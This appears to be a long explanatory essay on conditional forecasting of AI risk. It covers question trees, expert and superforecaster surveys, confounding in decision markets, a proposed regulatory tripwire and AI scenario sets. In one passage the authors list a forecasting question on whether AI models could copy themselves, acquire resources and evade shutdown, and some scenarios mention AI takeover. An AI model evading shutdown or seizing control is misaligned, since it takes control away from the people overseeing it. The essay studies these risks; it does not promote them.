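McCaslin and colleagues drew 75 questions from interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used their answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose most of the questions for a longer survey. In the end, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each forecast, covering 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

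| Question | Origin | Average percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
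| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that small groups will be able to afford to make extinction-level pathogens | Interviews | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% |
| AI passes a Turing test set up for a well-known bet, before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |

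Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025; chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but that gap could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

The comparison is biased in favour of the interview questions. The researchers chose most of them for their high scores in the quick round, given partly by the same eight raters. They chose the platform questions mainly by number of users, and people visit forecasting platforms to predict things that interest them. A fairer test would have applied the same filter to the 265 AI questions the researchers collected, nearly all from the two platforms. The result does show that popularity is a poor guide to which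 questions matter.

With eight raters, a single person can also change the results. One superforecaster scored the lockout question at 25%, which accounts for most of its 3.55% average. The other seven raters averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage would be roughly sixfold. The top question also ranked first because of one rater's strong opinion. The pathogen question had broader support, though nobody scored it above 5.2%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions.

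The raters' starting forecasts were also unstable. Their average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024, when seven of them worked through the 16 paths. Nearly all of the increase came from one person who moved from 1% to 4.2%, and another went from 0.1% to 0.4%. They may have been reacting to the news, or the exercise may have changed their minds. Such low probabilities are hard to judge, and the percentages in the table depend on them.

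A group of 11 experts, whose average forecast of extinction was about 17%, answered shorter surveys with a few questions each. They ranked the questions very differently from the superforecasters. The experts' most informative question was whether the world would still lack an AGI with good evidence of alignment by 2070, which scored 14.7% of the maximum, compared with 0.37% among superforecasters. The experts also found the later questions far more informative than those for 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.6%, so if they are right, the events of the next few years will do little to settle the argument.

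The filter may have discarded some of the experts' best questions. To check, the researchers included a randomly chosen question from the bottom half of the quick round, about companies letting AI make purchases on its own. The experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030. On the lockout question, their risk forecasts were nearly twice as high if the event happened, but this doesn't mean the event would cause the extra risk.

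The method is labor-intensive. The institute needed more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and many hours of forecasting, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

Nobody has yet tested the trees against events. The first rated interview questions resolve in 2030, when the institute could ask the same people for new forecasts and check whether their forecasts changed as they had predicted. Even that would only show whether forecasters can predict how they will update. Value of information measures how much people expect to learn from an event, and they may be wrong about what the event means for the final outcome.

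### Why sceptics and worriers still disagreed

In April and May 2023 the institute instead used indicator questions to find out why people disagree about AI risk. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Both groups read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

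Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast of one by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

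Both groups could summarise each other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. The researchers then tested whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things by 2030. For each of more than 30 questions, they calculated how much the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The answer would close about 5% of the gap.

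One pair of participants, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, shows how this works.

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Catastrophe if it does | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.2% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

The gap between the pair's forecasts would widen from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points if METR finds the abilities, and shrink to 19.2 points if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues put the chance of METR finding them at 22%, a compromise between the pair's two probabilities. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than before.

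The expected narrowing comes entirely from that compromise. By Yael's own numbers, the expected gap doesn't change, because a coherent forecaster's possible future forecasts average out to the present one. Only someone who considers the METR finding less likely than Yael does should expect the two forecasts to move closer. The question mostly tests whether Yael is too pessimistic about the next few years, and Blake's forecast hardly moves either way.

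Other sceptics said they would react more strongly. Their median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found these abilities, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The wording of the question may also affect the forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the results objected that one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the rest for models that need specialised hardware. Participants may also picture different things, as with the economists' rapid scenario. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine one that only technically meets the criteria.

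The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would learn most if several well-known alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, and sceptics would learn most if superforecasters raised theirs to at least 5%. These are weak indicators in practice because they don't show what would change the researchers' or superforecasters' minds.

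Some of the project's questions cover events that most AI timelines assume away.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Catastrophe if it happens (concerned) | Catastrophe if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
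| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

These figures are group medians from 2023, and participants spent no more than about ten minutes on each question. Even so, a concerned participant whose forecast was 25% could have given 9%, 10% or 40% instead, depending on which single condition they added. The pause scored only 0.27% of the maximum for the median concerned participant, because few expected it to happen. A low score means that an event is unlikely to change the forecast, but a forecaster may still need to mention the event when describing what the forecast assumes.

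The remaining disagreement was about the longer term and general outlook. The groups gave similar probabilities that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median probabilities were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Much of the gap in the original forecasts therefore depends on the condition "by 2100".

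The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fate of the large animals that died out when humans arrived. Answers to questions about 2030 can do little to settle that difference. The 5% figure is still a lower limit on what near-term events could explain, because the researchers scored one question at a time and several surprises together might bring the groups much closer.

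### Conditional pairs and comparing whole trees

The conditional pairs on Metaculus are the smallest possible trees, with a "parent" question about the condition and a "child" question about the outcome. Anyone can calculate the parent's value of information by combining the pair's forecasts with a forecast for the parent. In 2024, McCaslin and colleagues suggested that platforms sort their questions by this value, but no platform had done so by then.

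Metaculus later allowed the child question to have a number or a date as its answer. The parent must still be a yes-or-no question, but users now give a probability distribution for each branch. One example asks when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit, and when they will if it doesn't. The same format would suit AI timelines well, since forecasters could give one set of dates for AGI with a slowdown and another without.

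In August 2024 Metaculus opened *Conditional Trees*, a series with the study's final question, four of its most informative indicator questions and a conditional pair for each indicator. More people can take part than in the original study, but they have less reason to think hard. Users will wait until 2100 for a score, which will cover only the branch whose condition was met, and almost nobody will be alive to receive it if the answer is yes.

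Another limitation of pairs and surveys is that everyone must answer the same questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay based on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, proposes that people build their own trees and fill in each other's. In its example, Arjun thinks that governments are either competent or not, so questions about two different crises are nearly the same question to him. Bernice thinks that a government can handle one crisis well and the other badly, so she needs both questions. By filling in each other's trees, they can see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or which events tend to occur together.

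This would reveal more than comparing final forecasts, and more than the institute's project did, because the sceptics and the concerned group in that project shared one list of questions. It would also take more work, and people's trees may be too different to compare.

The essay also treats incoherent answers as useful, because it holds that a question which changes someone's mind must be informative. That is reasonable in conversation, but it is risky to score questions this way. Suppose a person starts at 10%, thinks about some event, and then gives 13% whether or not it happens. The event is irrelevant to the outcome, yet the formula would give it 1.4% of the maximum score, more than most of the questions in the trees study received. The person should first revise the overall forecast to 13%, which makes the score zero. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the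 forecast for "no" from the other answers.

Language models could make question trees much quicker to build. At a forecasting conference in 2023, the essay's author and Agrawal asked half the people in a room to write indicator questions for hard forecasts, such as the share of the world's married couples who will be same-sex in 2050. The other half scored these questions alongside questions from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that the pair had trained for the task, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's questions more informative. The test was very small, but GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so writing good questions may no longer take an hour of an expert's time, though finding out what would change a particular expert's mind still does.

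## Why a conditional probability does not show what a policy would do

The experts in the conditional trees study thought human extinction was more than twice as likely if AI first locked many people out of their money, votes or jobs than if it did not. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the results on an online forum, one reader was surprised. The reader agreed that such an event would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but argued that it would also be a warning, which might frighten governments and companies into taking the risk seriously enough to leave the world safer overall. The reader added that the evidence might be weak, because the most dangerous AI systems would probably avoid giving any warning.

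The institute's researchers offered three explanations. Only four to six experts had answered each question, so no single number was very reliable. The experts may also have thought that a lockout would provoke little reaction, or that it would be hard for society to recover from. A different kind of warning had produced the opposite result in the institute's study of sceptics and concerned participants. The concerned group, which overlapped heavily with these experts, would have lowered its forecast of catastrophe if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

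The sceptics would have raised their forecasts of the risk after the same deaths. Both responses are reasonable. A sceptic would learn mainly that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. A concerned participant already believes that, and would learn mainly that governments now have a reason to act. Each forecast combines what people would learn from the deaths with what the deaths would cause, and the number alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

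### Learning that something happened and making it happen

The probability of A if we learn that C happened, written P(A|C), can differ from the probability of A if we make C happen, which statisticians write as P(A|do(C)). *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, a 2025 post by the blogger Dynomight, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly, if at all.

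Forecasters could make the same mistake about AI regulation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will look dangerous in a few years, and that governments will regulate it mainly if it does. Suppose also that regulation halves the risk of a catastrophe whether or not AI looks dangerous.

| How AI looks | Chance | Chance of regulation | Catastrophe with regulation | Catastrophe without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
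| Dangerous | 50% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Safe | 50% | 20% | 1% | 2% |

If we learn that governments have regulated AI, there is an 80% chance that AI looks dangerous, and the risk is 80% × 10% + 20% × 1% = 8.2%. If we learn that they haven't, the risk is 20% × 20% + 80% × 2% = 5.6%. A legislator who compared these numbers would conclude that regulation adds 2.6 percentage points of risk.

To find out what regulation does, the legislator has to keep the chance of dangerous AI at 50% in both calculations, because passing a law doesn't change how AI looked beforehand. The risk is then 5.5% if governments always regulate and 11% if they never do. The 8.2% and 5.6% figures are still correct as forecasts, but they don't measure the effect of regulation.

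The law of total probability uses conditional probabilities, which here are a risk of 8.2% given regulation and 5.6% given none. Regulation has a 50% chance, so the unconditional risk is the average of the two, 6.9%. Averaging the risks if regulation were imposed (5.5%) or ruled out (11%) would give about 8.3%, which is too high. The distinction matters for AI timelines because a model that leaves out slowdowns is closer to a forecast of what would happen if someone ruled them out. If governments are most likely to step in when AI is advancing fastest, worlds without a slowdown will tend to be ones where AI was advancing more slowly anyway. Multiplying the model's forecast by the chance of no slowdown would then overstate how soon AI will arrive.

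### Betting on decisions

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A conditional market works the same way if its condition is met. If not, the market is void, like a conditional pair on Metaculus, and everyone gets their money back.

Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), imagines bets on whether carbon dioxide emissions will be higher in ten years that are void unless a climate treaty becomes law. The price might show that higher emissions are more likely with the treaty than without it. This could be because traders expect the treaty to backfire, or because they think it does nothing and voters will demand it only after emissions have risen. A play-money market in 2022 gave an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon if NATO declared a no-fly zone over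 Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% chance otherwise. Clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft could explain the gap, but it could also exist because leaders bold enough to declare the zone would probably take other risks.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should make decisions by running a conditional market for each option and choosing the one with the best price. Anyone who knows something that the price doesn't reflect can profit by trading on it, so the prices should pool information that no committee has. Hanson calls the idea "futarchy" when governments use it. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't, and list changing interest rates and dismissing a chief executive as other decisions that could use these markets.

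Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) used ordinary election markets to estimate that a candidate called Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about ten percentage points, compared with an unknown replacement. The estimate came from how the party's odds moved as the odds of Platner dropping out moved. As the post acknowledges, this works only if the news that moved both prices did not affect the party's prospects in some other way. The post suggests letting people directly trade contracts on whether the party would win if Platner stayed and if Platner dropped out. That would measure the conditional probabilities better, but they still would not show what replacing the candidate would do.

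*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, made this objection in general terms, and Dynomight revived it in 2025 with an example about Tesla. Suppose traders think replacing Elon Musk as chief executive would slightly raise the share price. They have also heard a rumour that the company's chair hates Musk and might wreck Tesla to hurt him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, so traders will pay less for shares in the market conditional on his firing. Someone who followed the prices would keep Musk, even though traders think firing him would help.

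The problem remains even if the market makes the decision. In another of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 for heads and cancels the bets on the other coin. A trader should pay more for coin B than for coin A. If others discover that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay out. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

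Someone then ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. People bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the final prices were right because everyone knew by then which kind of coin it was. Dynomight replied with a version where the error can last until the decision. Each day there is a one in 30 chance that the market closes, and an equal chance that everyone learns which kind of coin B is. If the market closes first, a contract on coin B is worth 59 cents. If the news comes first, the contract either rises to $1 or is refunded. A buyer would break even at about 74 cents, well above the 60 cents for coin A. The same calculation gives 67 cents for a trick coin with only a 50% chance of heads, so the market could select a coin that is clearly worse than coin A.

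Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), accepted that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He said the bias arises when someone decides using information that appeared after traders set the price. He had long called this "decision selection bias" and thought organisations could avoid it. He is probably right about a board that can fix the date of a vote and share what it knows. But governments deciding whether to restrict AI often have secret information and act when something alarming happens, and these are the conditions that cause the bias.

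### What the repairs cost

Hanson's simplest fixes are to let people with inside knowledge trade and to announce the moment of decision just beforehand, so that prices reflect everything the decision-maker knows. If the moment is uncertain, the organisation can run a market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options. This requires the decision-maker to give up secrecy and the freedom to react to late news, and every extra market needs traders.

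Dynomight proved that if bets are void whenever the price ends below some threshold, no payout rule will always lead people to bid what they believe. Two traders may agree about everything that will happen if the bets stand but disagree about what would happen if the bets are void. Under any payout rule, both expect the same profit, so both will pay the same price.

A more reliable repair is to decide at random in a small share of cases. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are void and the decision-maker can choose however they like, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker flips a coin to choose. The result of a coin flip is not evidence about the economy or the chair's grudges, so traders have to consider only what each option would cause. The drawback is that the organisation takes the worse of two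 options about 2.5% of the time.

The share of decisions made at random can be much smaller, but then traders have less reason to take part. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, proposes 0.1%. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, judges an action by what it would be evidence for.) To attract traders, an organiser who would normally put up $10,000 would have to put up $10 million, getting it back if the bets are void. The author thinks an insurer could cover this for little more than $10,000. An organiser could also run 1,000 markets, let traders use the same money in all of them, and void all but one at random. Commenters doubted that anyone would tie up so much money for so small a fee, and worried that someone could distort a price at little risk when the bets are almost always void. The author answered that the larger subsidies would reward others for correcting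 the price, though traders would still have to be willing to work for a very unlikely payout.

Hanson suggests a less harmful version in *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He would randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that a market has approved, because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This would give good estimates of what happens without a proposal, but the estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. A commenter noted that even the estimates without a proposal would be good only if the bets were conditional on the rejection being random.

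More formal work on honest forecasting reaches a similar conclusion. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) explain in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that every option must have some chance of being chosen, including options that the forecasts show to be worse. The organiser then multiplies the payouts to compensate for how unlikely the chosen option was. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a case where this rule is tolerable because the random choice costs only the price of repeating a study. People bet on whether scientific results will hold up, each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, and payouts are 20 times as large for those that are. When an option has only a tiny chance of being chosen, the payouts become so large that they vary wildly and the organiser risks heavy losses.

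Wang and Pfeiffer's solution is to pay forecasters for predicting evidence related to the outcome, rather than the outcome itself. For example, a company choosing between two products might have its own rough evidence about which will sell, and could pay experts for predicting that evidence. The payment does not depend on which product the company launches, so the company can always launch the better one. But this requires independent evidence that is correlated with success, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for catastrophes that have never happened.

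Other repairs use circumstances that the organiser doesn't control. A market about the effect of electing a president could be cancelled unless the vote is nearly tied, because the winner is then almost random, but such a close election may itself cause unrest. Setting the condition for next month and the outcome for two years later prevents the outcome from causing the condition, but it doesn't remove confounders such as the chair's hatred of Musk. Separate markets for booms and recessions would remove the state of the economy as a confounder, but not any confounders that nobody thought of.

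Randomizing decisions also works only if the people making them agree to it. A company worried about a lawsuit can't make its rival decide at random whether to sue, and no government will decide at random whether to regulate AI or deploy a dangerous model.

### Asking about the policy itself

A survey can ask directly about the effect of a policy. Karger and colleagues compared economic forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, and they state that the gap is not "a cleanly identified causal effect" of what AI can do. They asked respondents separately how much each of six policy proposals would change growth and labour force participation, both unconditionally and if AI progress is rapid. Respondents can then estimate what a job guarantee would do without considering what sort of government would adopt one.

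Some forecasting software now also separates the two questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting tool, recommends conditional forecasts for facts the user might learn, such as whether the US government restricted an AI model by mistake or because of a real foreign threat. The reason for the restriction affects how long it will last, and nobody can change that reason. For things the user controls, such as how much to fund a project, the guide recommends a different function, which forecasts the result of each choice and treats the choice as "a causal question rather than a correlational one".

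A forecaster can ask the right question and still get the answer wrong, and nobody can fully check the answer against real events. If a government passes a law, nobody sees what would have happened without it. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by testing 24 AI models on simulated worlds, which researchers can run a thousand times with and without a change.

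In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about what would happen later and asked them to revise a forecast. Where the fact mattered, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged the size of the change so badly that, on average, their forecasts were no better than before. In an epidemic simulator, the researchers introduced a vaccine and asked how many people would be infected. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The two simulations differ too much for these results to show that effects are easier to forecast than correlations. In the epidemic simulator, the models also had the disease's main parameters, and nobody has a comparable description of how a law would affect AI companies.

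### A tripwire for AI development

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), Jason Abaluck, a Yale economist who worked on the economic survey, proposes using conditional forecasts to regulate AI. A public agency or its contractor would run a set of AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading AI company's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if current or planned research continues. Regulators would pause the work if the chance rose too high, and let it resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

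Abaluck prefers this to rules that take effect when an AI system shows a dangerous ability, because the danger may come before anyone measures it. He doesn't set a general threshold, but says a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. He also wants the models to perform well against human forecasters first, on events that happen often enough to score, such as release dates and test results.

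His conditions are far more precise than those in most published timelines. One is that OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available to developers before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause.

Conditional forecasts avoid the problem that an unconditional forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A high unconditional forecast would lead to a pause and turn out wrong, while a low one that already allowed for a pause would result in no pause. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends conditional forecasts for such cases. But under Abaluck's plan, nobody could score the most alarming forecasts, because the pause would stop their condition from occurring.

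Abaluck concedes that forecasts of what each regulation would change are in principle "more relevant for decision-making", but argues that they depend too much on the details of the regulation, and that conditional forecasts can at least show that some action is needed. This is reasonable if the aim is only to warn, since a warning doesn't have to identify the best response. But a warning still requires one causal forecast, of what would happen if the work went ahead.

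An ordinary conditional forecast could make the research look too safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the forecasting models will find a serious danger within six months. If research continued all year regardless, the risk of disaster that year would be 30% with such a finding and 1% without one. But the tripwire will stop research if the models find a danger, so research will continue all year only if they find nothing. The risk given that research continues is therefore 1%, while the risk if regulators let it continue regardless is 20% × 30% + 80% × 1% = 6.8%. A 5% threshold would trigger a pause at 6.8% but not at 1%. The 1% figure would be good enough if everyone could count on the later warning to come in time, but Abaluck's reason for using forecasts is that it may not.

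A company's own choices can cause the same bias. If OpenAI would skip the safeguards only after its final tests had shown GPT-7 to be harmless, then learning that it had skipped them would be reassuring. The access that Abaluck wants would reduce this bias because, as Hanson points out, forecasters who know what the company knows can learn little from its decision. It would help less if the forecasts were made months before the final tests or if the company hid its results. Requiring GPT-7 to be a cause of the disaster wouldn't reduce the bias, since that only rules out disasters that had nothing to do with the model.

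Regulators could avoid much of this problem by asking how high the risk would be if the planned release went ahead regardless of later tests or forecasts. But they would need more information to choose a response. Comparing releases with and without safeguards would repeat the legislator's mistake, because companies will probably add the most safeguards to their most dangerous models. A pause at one company may do little if a rival is about to release something similar, so regulators would also have to ask how much risk would remain after a pause.

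## Scenario sets and whether to give them probabilities

Abaluck's regulators would act on the probability of a disaster. Many government planners have no such probability and don't want one. They use scenario planning instead, in which they consider several alternative scenarios together, called a scenario set, and ask how a decision would turn out in each.

### Building a set

Planners build a set of scenarios around a decision, such as whether an education ministry should pay for three-year retraining courses for office workers. They list the forces that could affect the result, such as AI's abilities, its price, employment law and the number of people reaching retirement age. Retirements are easy to predict, so they are the same in every scenario. The planners then choose two forces that are both important and hard to predict: how much office work AI can do by 2030, and how quickly employers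 adopt it. Combining a high and a low value of each gives four scenarios. The planners write each one as a story that explains how the world got there, and check how the courses would do in it. If AI is very capable and employers adopt it quickly, the ministry may spend three years training people for jobs that no longer exist.

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, trace the method to nuclear strategy work at RAND, which the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. RAND's first model of a nuclear strategy recommended overwhelming Soviet air defences with a fleet of ageing bombers that carried no bombs. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, decided that planners with no history to learn from should invent some, and wrote scenarios to give them "ersatz experience". The oil company Shell took up scenarios in the early 1970s. The method became more structured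 as it spread through business, and its best-known form is now a grid in which two uncertainties produce four worlds.

Planners can also combine more than two forces. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for *The future of AI* (2025), part of its project "Advanced AI: Possible Futures". CFG listed 25 factors and kept nine that could change major decisions and did not simply follow from one another. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

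CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, the mildest, AI companies run out of good training data and investors lose interest. The others are Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, the last of which ends in superintelligence.

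The nine factors don't include a global recession, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or a public backlash against AI, because CFG treated them as causes of the factors. But the Plateau story includes an American downturn, and one ending of the Arms Race story includes an invasion of Taiwan. Readers can therefore see how AI might develop if the usual assumptions fail, which they can't learn from a single date for AGI.

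### When the cases can add up to 100%

As with the branches of a forecast, planners can divide 100% among a set of scenarios only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. Someone could reasonably give a 50% chance to a scenario where AI replaces many workers and 60% to one where China catches up with the United States, because both could happen.

A different problem arises when the scenarios don't cover every possibility. Suppose planners give slow, steady and very fast progress probabilities of 30%, 40% and 15%, and put the chance of mass unemployment in these scenarios at 5%, 20% and 50%. Together the three scenarios contribute 17 percentage points to the overall chance of mass unemployment. The remaining 15% of probability, which no scenario covers, could add anything from zero to 15 points, so the overall chance is between 17% and 32%.

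A detailed story also has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, so any useful probability has to apply to the whole class of futures the story represents. Planners need a rule for deciding which futures are in that class.

CFG's 512 combinations meet both conditions, since exactly one must be true at any given date, but the five finished scenarios do not. One of CFG's rules removed every combination in which the US and Chinese governments race each other without AI that can greatly speed up research, because CFG thought such a race unrealistic. Another removed every combination in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. Together, the two rules eliminate 224 of the 512 combinations.

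CFG says it left out the harmless open models because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely" that they will exist. That is a sensible way to choose workshop topics, but anyone who divided 100% among the five scenarios would give no probability to a future that CFG doesn't consider unlikely.

CFG also ruled out scenarios in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else while the American lead over China is less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. These two conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is American. A Chinese company two years ahead would satisfy both definitions as CFG words them.

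The scenarios also overlap. CFG introduces them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. These two variables allow only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. The pause in one ending of Diplomacy can also give way to renewed competition that resembles Arms Race or Take-off.

A forecaster could fix the set by defining each case with a few of the nine questions and adding a case for all other outcomes. LEAP covers all outcomes more simply, by asking which of its three scenarios will best match reality.

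### Predictions, recommendations and ranges

Some of the best-known AI scenarios are not meant to cover the range of possible futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for example, wrote *AI 2027* as their best guess, with the stated goal of predicting accurately. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. They finished the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

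The two endings of "AI 2027" differ in how people respond to very capable AI, but both assume that it arrives in 2027. Neither is much use to a planner who expects it in 2035, and even the authors considered 2027 only the most likely year, not their median estimate.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China agree to stop AI from rapidly improving itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The agreement has four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely so that no company or country controls it, and keep the progress reversible. Reversibility includes destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, so a new race would not start with far more computing power.

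Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that this plan's authors see a 5% to 20% chance of it or something like it happening. Kokotajlo also gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead. People deciding whether to support the plan should compare the 15% with the risk under the alternatives. The plan's low odds aren't an argument against it, since a good proposal can be unlikely just because few people support it yet.

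Kokotajlo has also promoted "scenario scrutiny", which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast and which involves writing a policy out as a story to see where it breaks down. *AI 2040* soon received some of this scrutiny when a reader of the announcement objected that the story needs political leaders to accept by 2028 that they are in a race with China to build superintelligence, and that it omits a government takeover of the AI companies. Within a month, the authors had doubts about the order of events. The story puts the international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be better to start with domestic rules.

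Official bodies have published broader sets of scenarios. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They illustrate these scenarios with AI's time horizon for software tasks in 2030, at a 50% success rate: 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month, respectively.

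The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, from Slow Burn to Take-Off. They differ on six scales: AI's abilities, access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. For an earlier version, the office used five scales with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five.

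| Work | Purpose | What it describes | Treatment of slowdowns | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Prediction | One story with two endings | One ending | None for the endings |
| *AI 2040* | Recommendation | One policy path | The main subject | 5–20% for the plan or something like it |
| CFG | Range for policymakers | Five scenarios with two endings each | Included in some endings | Considered, then left out |
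| OECD paper | Range of AI abilities | Four paths, each with two variants | One possible cause of a stall or slower progress | None |
| UK government | Testing policies | Five scenarios | UK government action excluded | Out of scope |

The two official sets treat slowdowns differently, so a probability attached to a slowdown would have a different meaning in each set. The British scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can test policies against them. A probability for Slow Burn would therefore be conditional on no new British policy.

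In the OECD paper, progress may stall because current methods stop working, because investors withdraw or because governments halt it, deliberately or by accident. A single probability for a stall would combine all three causes, so a minister who heard that the chance was 10% couldn't tell how much came from the limits of the technology and how much from decisions that ministers themselves might make.

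### The argument over probabilities

None of the three sets assigns probabilities to its scenarios. CFG wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously, regardless of which was most likely. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence was too uncertain to support them, and the Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep.

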